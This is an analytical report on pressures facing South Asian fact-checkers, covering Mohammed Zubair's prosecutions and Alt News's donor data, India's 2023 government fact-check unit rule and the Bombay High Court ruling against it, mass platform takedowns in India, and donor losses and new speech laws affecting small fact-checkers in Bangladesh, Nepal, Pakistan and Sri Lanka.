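At the hearing on 2 July, the prosecutor said that Zubair had accepted payments from Pakistan, Syria, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates through Razorpay, which processed Alt News's online donations. Police then added an FCRA offence to the Delhi case. On 4 July, Alt News announced that Razorpay had blocked its account, but Razorpay soon restored it. On 5 July, Alt News said that Razorpay had "handed over all our donor data to the police" without informing it. The Wire reported the prosecutor's claim and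 the later events, and Quartz quoted Alt News's 5 July statement.

Delhi police had sent Razorpay a notice under section 91 of the criminal procedure code, which let the officer in charge of a police station demand documents without going to a judge. In The Hindu's *PAN, address of Alt News donors not shared with police, says Razorpay*, the company's chief executive, Harshil Mathur, said that all the lawyers he consulted had told him to comply, and that Razorpay had paused Alt News's account under its own policy until it understood the investigation. In Madhyamam's *Razorpay shared donor data with police*, police officials said that Razorpay had offered to freeze the account and that they had declined. In both versions, Razorpay itself decided to stop Alt News's donations.

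Alt News and Razorpay also disagreed about what the police received. According to ISAS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, Alt News accused Razorpay of passing on donors' phone numbers, email addresses and tax identities. Mathur said that the company had withheld tax numbers, addresses and postcodes because the police only needed to know whether any donations were foreign. He did not expressly deny sharing phone numbers or email addresses, either of which could identify a donor. He said that staff had tried to warn Alt News by phone and conceded that they could have tried other channels. Nobody told the donors either, according to *#Privacyofthepeople*, a post by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group that also used Razorpay.

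Mathur did support Alt News on the central point, saying that its account could receive only domestic payments because Razorpay did not allow foreign donations without FCRA approval. This makes the prosecutor's claim hard to accept as stated. A foreign donor is still possible, since a foreigner can hold an Indian bank account, but a payment that seemed to come from the Emirates could equally have come from an Indian citizen working there. The Supreme Court made no finding either way.

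Police in Uttar Pradesh also demanded financial records, including three years of balance sheets and bank statements, the directors' tax returns, and details of every donation since Alt News began. The Supreme Court noted that three police stations sent notices with identical wording, even though the allegations were essentially about tweets.

AsiaNews (2022) reported that many donors feared the government would target them next, and the Internet Freedom Foundation considered changing its payment company to reassure its own supporters. Alt News has published no figures showing whether people stopped giving, and donors who stopped out of fear would have had little reason to say so.

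### The Supreme Court's bail order

Zubair's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to quash the Uttar Pradesh FIRs or merge them with the Delhi case. Grover argued that his posts contained nothing criminal, and that he had tagged the police in several of them to ask for action against other people's speeches. Garima Prashad, representing Uttar Pradesh, replied that the posts had spread hate and could divide religious communities. She said that the state had set up a special investigation team to keep the peace, and that Zubair's repeated tweeting justified the use of criminal law.

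On 20 July 2022 three judges ordered Zubair's release by six o'clock that evening. They gave him interim bail in six cases; he already had bail in the seventh. Their first reason was that police can't arrest someone just because they have the power to. They must need the arrest for a purpose the law recognises, such as preventing the suspect from destroying evidence. Delhi police had already investigated Zubair's posts at length, so the judges saw no justification for holding him longer.

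The judges' second reason was the number of cases. Zubair would have to hire lawyers in several districts, apply for bail in each and travel between courts, even though the cases concerned much the same posts. The judges wrote that he was caught in a cycle in which "the process has itself become the punishment". They added that police appeared to have revived dormant FIRs from 2021 as new ones were filed.

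The judges therefore moved all the Uttar Pradesh investigations to Delhi police and disbanded the state's special team. They extended the bail and the transfer to any later FIR about the same posts. They refused Prashad's request to ban Zubair from tweeting while on bail, because a ban would have stopped him from practising his profession and expressing opinions.

The judges did not quash any of the cases, and told Zubair to take that request to the Delhi High Court. The merger spared him from defending himself in several district courts, but it gave every investigation to the police unit that had first arrested him.

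### The 2024 case

On 29 September 2024, Yati Narsinghanand, the head priest of the Dasna Devi temple in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, made incendiary remarks about the Prophet Muhammad in a speech. From 3 October, Zubair posted clips of this speech and older ones, and complained that the authorities were doing too little. A crowd attacked the temple on the night of 4 October.

Three days later police registered an FIR on a complaint by Udita Tyagi, a politician from India's ruling BJP. Newslaundry's *Another FIR against Mohammed Zubair, this time for tweets on Narsinghanand* (2024) reported that she called the violence a planned conspiracy and also named an opposition member of parliament and a Muslim cleric. Tyagi is general secretary of a trust that bears the priest's name, according to The News Minute's *Allahabad HC bench recuses itself from hearing journalist Zubair's case*. She said she was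 inside the temple during the attack and received death threats after Zubair's posts.

In November, police added to the case section 152 of India's new criminal code, which covers acts that endanger the country's sovereignty, unity or integrity. Critics call it the old sedition law under a new name. Newslaundry's *'Instead focus on prosecuting hate mongers'* (2024) quoted Alt News as calling the move an example of "how state machinery is being used to intimidate" people who expose hate and misinformation.

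Zubair asked the Allahabad High Court to quash the FIR. One bench recused itself. Newslaundry's *'Not dreaded criminal'* (2024) reported that another bench barred his immediate arrest on 20 December, calling him "not a dreaded criminal" and suggesting that the case was at most about promoting enmity between groups.

The Allahabad High Court's judgment in *Mohammad Zubair Versus State of U.P.* (2025) records both sides' arguments in full. The state blamed the protest at the temple on Zubair's posts and said he had falsely claimed that the police were doing nothing about Narsinghanand. It said the priest faced 24 cases and that police had filed charges in 21 of them. Zubair's lawyers answered that he had only reproduced the speeches and criticised the official response as too mild, which section 152 expressly allows. They also cited an FIR that, they said, attributed the attack to the priest's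 own remarks. The speech and Zubair's first posts both came before the attack, so the order of events cannot settle the dispute.

On 22 May 2025 the judges refused to quash the FIR. They accepted that Zubair seemed to know about the cases against the priest and seemed to think them too lenient. They wrote that his posts did not appear to exceed his freedom of speech, but added that "what inputs the State had one does not know". They did not decide whether the posts could amount to an offence under section 152, because the FIR seemed to disclose some lesser offences and Supreme Court precedents discouraged quashing an FIR in part. Zubair remained under investigation for a crime punishable by life imprisonment, although no court had decided that his words could fit its definition.

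The Allahabad High Court protected Zubair from arrest until the investigation ends, or until police file charges, as Newslaundry's *Allahabad HC refuses to quash FIR against Zubair over Narsinghanand tweet* (2025) put it. In return, he must cooperate with the investigation and may not leave India.

As of December 2026 no verdict is publicly known in any of the nine cases.

| Case | Subject | Latest known position |
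|---|---|---|
| Delhi, June 2022 | The film still, other posts and alleged foreign donations | On bail since July 2022; police still held his devices in January 2025 |
| Muzaffarnagar, July 2021 | Alleged false evidence, insult and intimidation | Charges filed; on bail; moved to a Delhi court in July 2022 |
| Ghaziabad, Chandauli and Lakhimpur, 2021; Hathras (two), 2022 | Posts | On interim bail; moved to Delhi police in July 2022 |
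| Sitapur, June 2022 | Posts | As above; free since September 2022 to ask the Delhi High Court to quash it |
| Ghaziabad, October 2024 | Posts about Narsinghanand | FIR upheld in May 2025; no arrest during the investigation; may not leave India |

### The charge of partisanship

Tyagi's lawyers told the Allahabad court that Zubair was a "busy body" who was always looking for mistakes in the government's work. Finding mistakes in what governments say is a large part of a fact-checker's job, so this alone is a weak complaint. A stronger one would be that Alt News looks for mistakes on only one side. The organisation says it has no political affiliation and takes no corporate money, but it could still choose its targets unfairly. The court files contain no count of whom it checks or how often it finds them wrong.

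Alt News might have been able to answer the charge better if it had kept its IFCN certificate, since an outside assessor would have reviewed its work regularly. The certificate probably wouldn't have swayed the police, though, because the cases mostly concern posts Zubair made under his own name, including jokes and opinions, rather than the verdicts on Alt News's website. The posts still harmed the organisation, because police treated its bank records and donors as part of the investigation into him.

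### What protected Alt News

Alt News had many small donors, so no single donor could close it by leaving, and it was still publishing and asking readers for money the year after the arrest. But the online donations all passed through one company, which could halt them on its own initiative. A second payment company would have kept some money coming in but would not have protected the donors' privacy, since police could have sent it the same notice. An AI evaluator that replaced a few large funders with thousands of small ones would also take on this risk.

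Good lawyers and the Supreme Court helped Zubair himself the most. His petition reached the judges on 18 July 2022, and he was free two days later, after 23 days in jail by Newslaundry's count (2022). The courts were much slower to deal with his other complaints. In July 2022 he had also challenged the order that gave police four days to question him. The Delhi High Court closed that petition in January 2025 as no longer relevant, without deciding whether the order was lawful, according to The Siasat Daily's *2018 Tweet case*. Bail also does not protect a journalist's sources, who may be identifiable from his laptop. The High Court told Zubair to ask a lower court for the devices that police had taken two and a half years earlier, Newslaundry (2025) reported.

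The Supreme Court's protection against new FIRs covered only Zubair's old posts, so police in Uttar Pradesh could open another case in 2024. He could ask a judge to limit the harm only after a case had begun. The safe harbour that some AI researchers want is meant to prevent such cases.

The effect of public attention is harder to assess. Foreign broadcasters covered Zubair's 2022 arrest, and a group of rights organisations condemned the later case in Index on Censorship's *Human rights organisations condemn criminal complaint lodged against award-winning journalist Mohammed Zubair* (2024). This may have helped him find good lawyers and get a quick hearing, and a little-known reporter in a small town might have waited much longer for both. But in Allahabad the state cited his roughly 1.5 million followers as evidence of the harm his posts could do. His lawyers argued that his following was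 too "meagre" to endanger the country. The judges decided that he was "definitely" influential, and that his posts could affect many people if some of them misunderstood what he meant.

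## The Indian government's own fact-check unit and the court challenge to it

In April 2023, between the first and second rounds of police cases against Zubair, the Indian government gave itself the power to declare online posts about its own work false. Platforms that kept such posts would risk losing their legal protection. The Bombay High Court struck down the power in September 2024, and the government has appealed. Since February 2026, platforms have had to obey takedown orders within three hours, so officials can get posts removed without a fact-check unit.

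### The 2023 rule

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act normally protects a platform from liability for what its users post, but only if the platform follows the central government's guidelines. The government can therefore change the conditions for this protection without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

The Indian government amended its guidelines for online platforms on 6 April 2023. *Kunal Kamra vs Union Of India* (Patel, 2024), the first of three judges' opinions on the change, quotes the new text in full. Platforms already had to make "reasonable efforts" not to host several kinds of material, including obscene posts and patently false information. The amendment added anything about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". The electronics and IT ministry would choose the unit, a government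 office that declares claims about the government true or false.

Suppose a Facebook post claims that a ministry paid twice the market price for medical masks, and the unit calls the post misleading. The rule did not require the unit to hear from the author or give reasons. If Facebook kept the post and the mask supplier sued for defamation, Facebook might have to defend a claim that section 79 would normally have stopped. Facebook would lose almost nothing by deleting one post, so it would probably delete it even if the price was correct.

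The government could already answer false claims through PIB Fact Check, which its press office, the Press Information Bureau (PIB), runs on social media. But platforms could ignore its findings. The people who challenged the rule argued that the new unit, by contrast, would have "fangs and claws".

The government could also block posts under section 69A of the Act for reasons such as national security and public order, but not for being false. Gokhale (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters*, describes the safeguards on this power. Officials must record their reasons, a committee examines each request and makes reasonable efforts to identify the author or the platform, and a second committee meets at least every two months and can reverse a block. The 2023 rule, which did cover falsehood, had none of these safeguards.

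### The split decision and the third judge

Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian who jokes about politics, asked the Bombay High Court to strike down the rule. The Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines filed their own petitions. In September 2023 the government told the court that it would not set up the unit before the judgment.

On 31 January 2024 the two judges split, with Gautam Patel voting to strike down the rule and Neela Gokhale voting to uphold it. The case went to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, who could decide only the points on which the first two had disagreed.

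Chandurkar's opinion, the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra Versus Union of India* (2024), describes what happened while he was hearing the case. On 11 March he refused to hold the government to its earlier promise, and on 20 March the government set up the unit. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day because the case raised core questions about free speech, but did not rule on which side was right. Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September, and the Bombay High Court issued its final order, *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024), six days later.

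### The judges' reasons

India's constitution lets the state restrict speech for eight purposes, including public order, defamation and the security of the state. Patel held that the right to speak is different from a "right to the truth", so the state cannot suppress a statement merely because it is false. Chandurkar agreed, relying partly on a 1961 case about a law that tied the number of pages in a newspaper to its price. The Supreme Court had rejected that law because public benefit was not among the permitted reasons for restricting speech. Deccan Herald quotes Chandurkar's conclusion that it is "not the responsibility of the State" to ensure that citizens receive only information its own unit has not called false.

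Gokhale tried to save the rule by reading it narrowly. In 2015 the Supreme Court had limited another part of section 79 to the eight permitted purposes. She held that the same limit applied here, so a platform would lose its protection only if a post was both false and harmful in one of those eight ways. She also thought a platform could attach a disclaimer instead of deleting the post. This would have made the rule much milder, but the 2023 text mentions neither the limit nor disclaimers, and a cautious platform might not have wanted to test her reading in court.

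The judges also disagreed about whether the rule was too vague. "Anything could be said to be 'fake'," Patel wrote, and he called "misleading" entirely subjective, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Gokhale replied that the words have clear ordinary meanings. According to *Judgment Matrix*, Gupta's (2024) comparison of the three opinions, Chandurkar sided with Patel and thought the vagueness could lead platforms to censor themselves. Fact-checkers use words like "misleading" all the time, but a bad rating from one of Meta's partners reduces a post's audience, whereas the government's label could have left the platform without its defence in court.

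Patel also objected on equality grounds that the rule protected only the central government from falsehoods. He could find no reason to treat its business differently from any other subject. Gokhale gave no opinion on this, so Chandurkar had no disagreement to resolve and Patel's view stood. The rule would also have covered an article online but not the same article in a printed newspaper. Patel and Chandurkar both found this arbitrary, according to Gupta.

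For fact-checkers, the judges' most important disagreement was over whether the government could judge claims about itself. Patel and Chandurkar held that it could not, because it would be a judge in its own cause. Gokhale reasoned that officials are not biased just because the government appoints them, and that users could complain to the platform, then to an appeals committee, and finally to a court. She also thought the challenge was premature, because it rested on fears of what the unit might do.

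Gokhale was right that nobody could point to an actual abuse. But Patel also objected to the unit's design. The unit did not have to warn anyone, hold a hearing or explain its decisions, so it would have been hard to tell an honest mistake from a politically convenient one. Chandurkar noted in his opinion that Gokhale did not address these procedural objections.

### The government's best argument

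Tushar Mehta, the government's Solicitor General, argued that fake videos and invented news had become so convincing that the government had to act. By Patel's account, Mehta said the unit would only detect falsehoods, and would check claims about official business, not the statements of individual politicians. A platform that kept a flagged post would lose only its immediate immunity. It could still defend itself if someone sued, and a judge would make the final decision. In the hearing before Chandurkar, Mehta added that the right to free speech includes a right to receive correct information.

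This argument is strongest when only the government knows whether a claim is true. If a forged ministry circular promises 50,000 rupees to everyone with an identity card, the ministry knows at once that it is fake, but an independent fact-checker may have to wait days for a reply while people send their bank details to a fraudster.

Even without the 2023 rule, the ministry can publish a denial, and independent fact-checkers can cite it. The rule mainly added pressure on platforms to act on the denial. That pressure would matter most when the denial was doubtful, because platforms and readers would have less reason to accept it voluntarily.

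Mehta's point about judges also depends on someone being willing to go to court. The platform would have little reason to defend one user's post. The user could petition the High Court, but few people would hire a lawyer over a post about the price of masks.

### The appeal

On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the Bombay judgment in the meantime (Bawa, *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*, 2026). The Association of Indian Magazines told Moneylife that the government therefore cannot operate the unit while the appeal continues (*Fact Check Unit Row*, 2026).

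At the hearing, the petitioners asked who would decide what was fake. According to The Wire, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake". Mehta also said the government did not intend to suppress humour, satire or criticism. Chief Justice Surya Kant was concerned about the material he had seen, and said false content could be dangerous and harm public institutions. But he said any system for regulating it would need clearly defined safeguards. The court sent the appeal to three judges and said it would lay down principles for curbing misinformation, the Supreme Court Observer reported. Its judgment could therefore cover much more than whether this rule survives.

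The appeal may also expand to cover the government's wider takedown powers. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused four other cases about those powers, including one brought by the social media company X and another by Kamra. The government has asked the court to hear them together with its fact-check appeal, according to thetechtrace's *Edition 34*. As of December 2026, no decision on the appeal is publicly known, and the unit still has no legal power over platforms.

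### What official fact-checkers publish

PIB Fact Check was already publishing before the 2023 rule, so its record gives some idea of how an official unit might have used the new power. In *Arbiters of Truth*, Alam, Bilal and Hossain (2025) compared PIB Fact Check with the fact-checking account of Pakistan's information ministry and with four independent services. They collected 312 items in English, mostly from November and December 2022. The Pakistani ministry had posted only six items in those two months, so they extended its sample to cover September 2022 to February 2023.

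| Fact-checker | Items | Politics | Business, finance and economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIB Fact Check (Indian government) | 44 | 27.3% | 40.9% |
| BOOM (India) | 132 | 34.8% | 2.3% |
| AFP India | 21 | 42.8% | 0% |
| Fact Checker MoIB (Pakistani government) | 17 | 100% | 0% |
| Soch Fact Check (Pakistan) | 87 | 34.5% | 3.5% |
| AFP Pakistan | 11 | 45.5% | 0% |

The table makes PIB look less political than it was. The researchers found that its posts on business and the economy also concerned political institutions, including the prime minister. Sorting posts by subject was somewhat subjective, and the two people who tested the categories agreed less often than researchers usually want.

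The researchers then read the 61 official posts closely to see what evidence they gave. PIB never explained why a claim was false. For example, it rejected a claim that a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi had cost 300 million rupees, but did not say what the visit had cost. The Pakistani ministry usually posted a screenshot marked as fake, with the same paragraph condemning fake news as unethical and illegal. It published a rebuttal only once, attaching a press release in which parliament denied that its members' trip to Canada had cost $1.6 million. That rebuttal did not give the real cost either.

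Both governments mostly used their fact-checks to defend themselves. Every Pakistani post was about the government of the day or politicians connected with it. PIB mostly rejected claims about Modi, the ministries, the president and the Supreme Court. It named YouTube channels and websites as sources of false claims, but did not correct any mainstream news outlet in the period. It also published useful warnings about false rumours that people's SIM cards would stop working and about frauds that charged fake registration fees.

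An office that answers false claims about the government can be expected to correct the government's critics more often than its supporters. The missing figures in PIB's post about Modi's visit are a more serious failing, because the government was in the best position to supply them. The IFCN's Code would have required that evidence, but readers had to take the government's word.

The study can't show how much better the independent fact-checkers were, because the researchers did not examine their evidence in the same way. They also compared posts on Twitter with articles on websites, which have more room for sources. The sample is small and four years old, and either government may have changed its methods since. Still, Alam and colleagues cite earlier research that also found official fact-checkers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand defended their governments.

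### Pressure through platforms

The Indian government can get posts removed without a fact-check unit. Between January and June 2026, Meta restricted 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India under local law, up from 41,400 in the previous six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million.

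*Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Zahra, 2026) links the surge to changes in the IT rules that took effect on 20 February. Platforms now have three hours to obey a government takedown order, down from 36. They must also automatically block identical copies of already flagged content. Meta said most of the restrictions came from these automated requirements and did not reflect a similar rise in individual orders.

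Removal orders have also risen, from about 2,300 between October 2024 and October 2025 to nearly 200,000 between March and July 2026, according to a Reporters Without Borders count cited in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026). The orders come through Sahyog, a government portal that police and other agencies can use. Meta has reportedly connected its systems to the portal and carries out the orders without any employee reading them.

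Even if all 200,000 orders had gone to Meta, they would equal less than 4% of the items it restricted. The periods differ slightly and one order may cover several posts, but the gap fits Meta's explanation that software found most of the items. If software finds 10,000 copies of one video, the total rises by 10,000, so the 5.44 million figure is not a count of officials' decisions.

The total shows that Meta can now restrict content in India on a scale that no staff could review post by post within three hours. It doesn't show how much of the material was false, how much was legitimate criticism, or how many posts by fact-checkers Meta restricted. The material includes posts about online gambling and gaming, fake images of public figures, harassment of women and incitement between religious communities, some of which most people would want removed.

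Some of the orders have affected political speech. The Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical youth movement, has 24.8 million followers on Instagram, more than any Indian political party. Its account became temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July 2026, and Instagram cited a "legal request". In October, the day after another large protest, Instagram restricted a video of police trying to detain a woman as she clung to a pole. The video had more than 11 million views. Both cases fall outside the six months that the 5.44 million figure covers, so they illustrate how the system works but are weak evidence of what that total included.

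Alt News examined several restrictions from July and found, Iyer reports, that Meta's notices cited only a legal request or an automated system. The notices did not identify who had ordered the restriction or give a reason, and they offered users no way to appeal. A fact-checker that received such a notice would not know whom to challenge. Under the 2023 rule, it would at least have known which government office had called its work misleading.

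Automated removal also poses a particular risk to fact-checkers, who often show part of a false video to explain what is wrong with it. If officials order the original removed, software that looks for copies may remove the fact-check as well. Meta has to obey these orders, but it also pays its Indian fact-checking partners, and it has little time to defend their posts even if it wants to.

### Whether a state may judge claims about itself

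The *Kamra* case raises the wider question of whether a state may run or license the body that judges its own claims. A state can clearly publish its own version of events, and the petitioners did not try to stop PIB from doing so. The question is harder when the state's verdict affects what other people may publish.

Verdictum's *Bombay HC Delivers Split Verdict On Pleas Against IT Rules Amendment* quotes Patel as calling it "unthinkable" that any single body, "be it the government or anyone else", could decide alone what was false. On this view, giving the unit's powers to a private company would not have made them acceptable. Gokhale was right that a government salary does not prove bias, since the state pays judges and public auditors, who regularly contradict it. But judges hear both sides and publish reasons that a higher court can review, and ministers usually can't dismiss them for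 an unwelcome ruling. The 2023 rule included none of these safeguards for the fact-check unit.

Under a licensing system, independent organisations would do the judging, and the state would decide which of them were qualified. Some governments want to license AI assessors in this way, although those assessors would mostly judge companies' claims rather than the state's. A government that could withdraw a licence after an embarrassing verdict would still have much of the influence that Patel objected to. The Bombay judges did not have to decide how to prevent this, because the Indian government had proposed to run the unit itself.

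## Small fact-checkers in Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka after the loss of donors

Many fact-checkers in Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka are small teams inside a university, a company or a charity, which provides their office and often their salaries. Foreign donors have supported several of these teams or their hosts. In 2025 the US government closed its aid agency, USAID. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation that Congress finances, suspended grants when the government withheld its funding. All four countries had also recently changed their rules on online speech.

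### Hosts, staff and funders

The table sets out what seven fact-checkers have disclosed. Some of the entries are several years old.

| Fact-checker | Host | Staff | Declared funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor Scanner (Bangladesh) | RSB Media & Research, a firm in Dhaka | 9 in 2021 | NGO projects, digital revenue, donations, founders |
| Dismislab (Bangladesh) | Digitally Right, a private company | About 6 in 2024 | The host's research and business revenue |
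| FactWatch (Bangladesh) | University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh | 9 in 2022, plus student interns | The American Center in Dhaka at first; Meta since 2021 |
| South Asia Check (Nepal) | Panos South Asia, a media charity | No figure given | NED and Open Society Foundations, as of 2021 |
| NepalFactCheck.org (Nepal) | Center for Media Research – Nepal, with the blog MySansar | 2 hired for the 2026 election, plus freelancers | The host's projects, the IFCN, small contributions |
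| Soch Fact Check (Pakistan) | Green & White, a private company | 6 in 2022 | The company's directors; an IFCN grant in 2025 |
| FactCheck.lk (Sri Lanka) | Verité Research, a think tank | "A large team", partly advisers | Two foreign media charities, the IFCN, the host |

According to Dismislab's *Transparency*, an outside firm audits Digitally Right every year, and the owners manage Dismislab's finances and operations but stay out of its editorial decisions. The page does not name Digitally Right's clients, which include media outlets and NGOs, so readers cannot tell whether Dismislab is ever checking one of them. Minhaj Aman, reviewing Dismislab's work in 2024, described a team of "just half a dozen", while Dismislab's *Who We Are* lists nine people.

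Rumor Scanner launched in March 2020 and had nine team members, according to IFCN's *Rumor Scanner* (2021). It told the Dhaka Tribune, in *Reliable Brokers*, that it is funded by a mix of NGO projects, digital revenue, unconditional donations and its founders' own money. It remained busy after the American funding cuts began, detecting 298 cases of misinformation in March 2025 and 296 in April, according to Risingbd's *Rumor Scanner detects 296 misinformation cases in April* (2025).

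There is a dispute about who founded Rumor Scanner. Another Bangladeshi fact-checker, BD FactCheck, reported in 2020 that the founders belonged to a group Facebook had punished for trying to compromise the accounts of activists, journalists and religious minorities. Abeywardana, Acharya, Murthi and colleagues' *Managing the Misinformation Effect*, a study for the International Federation of Journalists, repeats the allegation and adds that Rumor Scanner then removed references to the group from its website. Qadaruddin Shishir, who wrote that chapter of the study, co-founded BD FactCheck and so was describing a competitor, though he also credited Rumor Scanner with some good work. The IFCN certified Rumor Scanner in July 2021, after the allegation.

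IFCN's *FactWatch* (2022) shows how much a platform contract can change a small team. FactWatch began in 2017 as a project of a university journalism department. It joined Meta's programme in May 2021 and published at least 40 articles a month from June. By February 2022 it had nine core staff, more than double the number a year earlier. It also took two to four student interns each semester.

In Nepal, South Asia Check was the country's only IFCN signatory at the start of 2022. It published 27 fact-checks between January and late November 2021, according to IFCN's *South Asia Check* (2022). In the six months before its application it had published 16, below the IFCN's minimum of about 24. The assessor counted its explainers and similar posts towards the total and recommended renewal. South Asia Check's present state is unclear because the record ends there. One of its former editors later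 started Nepal Check and told Press Partners that the new site was "mostly a volunteer effort" while the team applied to international funders.

NepalFactCheck.org started in March 2020 to answer false claims about the coronavirus. Its host, CMR-Nepal, counted 92 fact-checks in 2025. According to *Nepal Fact Check*, a profile by Media Bias Fact Check, an American site that rates news sources, a five-member advisory committee reviews the editor's work and any complaints, and CMR-Nepal can appoint or discipline the editor only on the committee's recommendation.

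Soch Fact Check had no outside donor in 2022. IFCN's *Soch Fact Check* (2022) records that the directors of its parent company paid for it and that it took no money from any government or party, Pakistani or foreign. The assessor noted that Soch had supplied the parent company's registration papers but no document proving that the two were connected, a gap already raised in 2020. She accepted the terms and conditions on Soch's website as evidence and passed Soch.

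FactCheck.lk checks statements by senior decision-makers in Sri Lanka. International Media Support, a Danish charity, paid for its first year, which ended in April 2019, and the American charity Internews supported it afterwards. According to FactCheck.lk's *Who We Are*, Verité Research keeps the site going "during the gaps in financial support". The latest grant listed on that page dates from June 2023.

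### The loss of American money

These fact-checkers' exposure to the American cuts is much easier to show than their losses. The IFCN survey that linked USAID's closure to smaller media budgets in Asia gives no amounts for individual countries. Most of the fact-checkers' own statements predate 2025 or leave out amounts.

South Asia Check had the most direct exposure. In its November 2021 application, it told the IFCN that it had received no support from foreign state or political actors, and it named NED as a funder on the same form. The assessor agreed that NED was a non-state body, which is legally correct because NED is a private nonprofit. But nearly all of NED's money comes from Congress, so an American administration could stop the payments, as the 2025 suspension showed. The form included a question about whether a government might influence the fact-checks, but none about whether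 a government could end the funding. The IFCN's record does not give the size of NED's grant or say whether South Asia Check still had one in 2025.

FactWatch's disclosure has a similar weakness. FactWatch called the American Center in Dhaka "a non-political entity", although the American embassy runs it. The centre's funding had run out by the end of 2018. In 2022 FactWatch described USAID as one of several organisations it worked with, without saying that USAID paid it. By then Meta was its declared source of financial support, so a cut in Meta's fees would probably have hurt FactWatch more than the closure of USAID did.

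FactCheck.lk and NepalFactCheck.org had weaker links to the same funding. FactCheck.lk had support from Internews, which relied heavily on USAID, but it does not say when that support ended. CMR-Nepal held provincial events in 2022 with the International Republican Institute, which NED helps to finance. CMR-Nepal's news page lists UNESCO and Oslo Metropolitan University among the supporters of its 2025 and 2026 projects, so it had other donors by the time of the cuts. In a commentary for Poynter (2026), NepalFactCheck.org's project head, Ujjwal Acharya, and its editor, Umesh Shrestha, recalled often struggling to find money over six years, but they did not blame any particular donor.

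Some losses of donor money may not show up in a fact-checker's accounts. Suppose USAID pays an NGO to improve public debate before an election, the NGO buys a study from a research company, and the company spends part of the fee on its fact-checking team. When USAID closes, the team's accounts show only that its parent company earned less. Dismislab and Rumor Scanner could both lose money in this way, because Dismislab depends on a research company's revenue and Rumor Scanner depends partly on NGO projects. Neither names the clients or projects in the statements above, so an outsider cannot check whether this has happened.

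Soch was probably the least affected, since it had no American funding in 2022. Its directors could still stop paying, and a team with one private backer has little warning if that happens.

### New speech laws

In January 2025 Pakistan added section 26A to its cybercrime law, the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act. It allows up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million rupees, or both, for intentionally spreading information that a person knows or has reason to believe is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. Fact-checkers regularly publish claims they know to be false in order to correct them. A judge should recognize that purpose, but Zubair's cases in India showed that a journalist can spend weeks in jail before a judge considers what a post meant.

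Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act, which parliament passed in January 2024, is closer to the Indian government's fact-check unit. It sets up a five-member commission, appointed by the president, that can direct people and internet companies to remove certain kinds of false statements. A person whose false statement threatens national security, public health or public order can face up to five years in prison. FactCheck.lk has more reason than most to worry about the commission because it mainly checks statements by senior officials.

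In Bangladesh, by contrast, the interim government replaced the Cyber Security Act of 2023 in May 2025 with an ordinance that dropped nine of its sections, including the one on defamation. The ordinance needs the next parliament's approval to remain in force. FactWatch had worked under the earlier laws, and in 2022 its IFCN assessor wrote of "a crackdown on freedom of expression" in the country.

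Prosecutors or regulators could try to use these provisions against fact-checkers, but that is not evidence that anyone has used them against Soch, FactCheck.lk or a Bangladeshi fact-checker.

An effect on a fact-checker's work has been documented in Nepal. On 4 September 2025 the government announced a ban on 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and X, "citing regulatory non-compliance", according to The Nepal Weekly's *Trending News*. Four days later, young people marched on parliament to demand an end to corruption and the ban. Police shot and killed 19 of them, and the government fell after a day of disorder and arson, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Nepal* (2026).

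That evening people shared a video, claiming that protesters were trying to burn down Pashupatinath, the country's most revered Hindu temple. Within a few hours NepalFactCheck.org showed that the footage was old. Acharya and Shrestha wrote that mainstream media and social media users cited the correction and that the video then spread less, but that they could not prove the correction had saved lives. In two days they managed to check five of hundreds of false claims. CMR-Nepal, which counts six fact-checks for the whole uprising, later published a study of how misleading content spread during the blackout. The ban therefore did not stop false claims from circulating, and it closed the main channels where fact-checkers would normally find and answer them.

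The government did not aim the ban at fact-checkers, and nobody appears to have prosecuted NepalFactCheck.org over its work that week. But 2025 was a bad year for Nepalese journalists. The Federation of Nepali Journalists' *Press freedom violations in 2025* reported about three times as many violations as in 2024. It also criticised harsh amendments to the press law and a temporary halt to registering media outlets and renewing their registration. Fact-checkers also need registration for their IFCN certificates.

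### The IFCN's grants

The IFCN's main grant programme is its Global Fact Check Fund, which started in 2023 with $13.2 million from Google and YouTube (Poynter 2023). Until 2025 the fund offered grants of $25,000, which could pay for ordinary running costs, and grants of $50,000 and $100,000, which were for new projects and required more evidence of results (IFCN, *Global Fact Check Fund*). By May 2025 it had distributed more than $8.5 million to 174 organisations in 72 countries, and Soch was one of 23 organisations that received $25,000 that month (IFCN 2025).

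Later in 2025 the IFCN changed the fund to help fact-checkers survive. Recipients of the new $30,000 grants, called SUSTAIN, can spend them on keeping staff, continuing to publish or finding new revenue, and have lighter reporting requirements. Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis* reported that 25 of 51 eligible applicants received grants in the first round, including NepalFactCheck.org and two Indian outlets, NewsMobile and TeluguPost. The list includes nobody from Bangladesh, Pakistan or Sri Lanka, but it does not show whether anyone there applied. A second round in May 2026 gave another $750,000 to 25 groups, according to Poynter's *News Releases*. A further round is expected for 2027, according to an IFCN call posted on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

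The change also excluded some newcomers. Organisations without an IFCN certificate could apply for the earlier $25,000 grants if a certified fact-checker endorsed them, and nine of the 23 recipients in May 2025 had done so. But only certified fact-checkers can apply for SUSTAIN. A volunteer site such as Nepal Check in its first months would have to be certified before it could ask for help with salaries.

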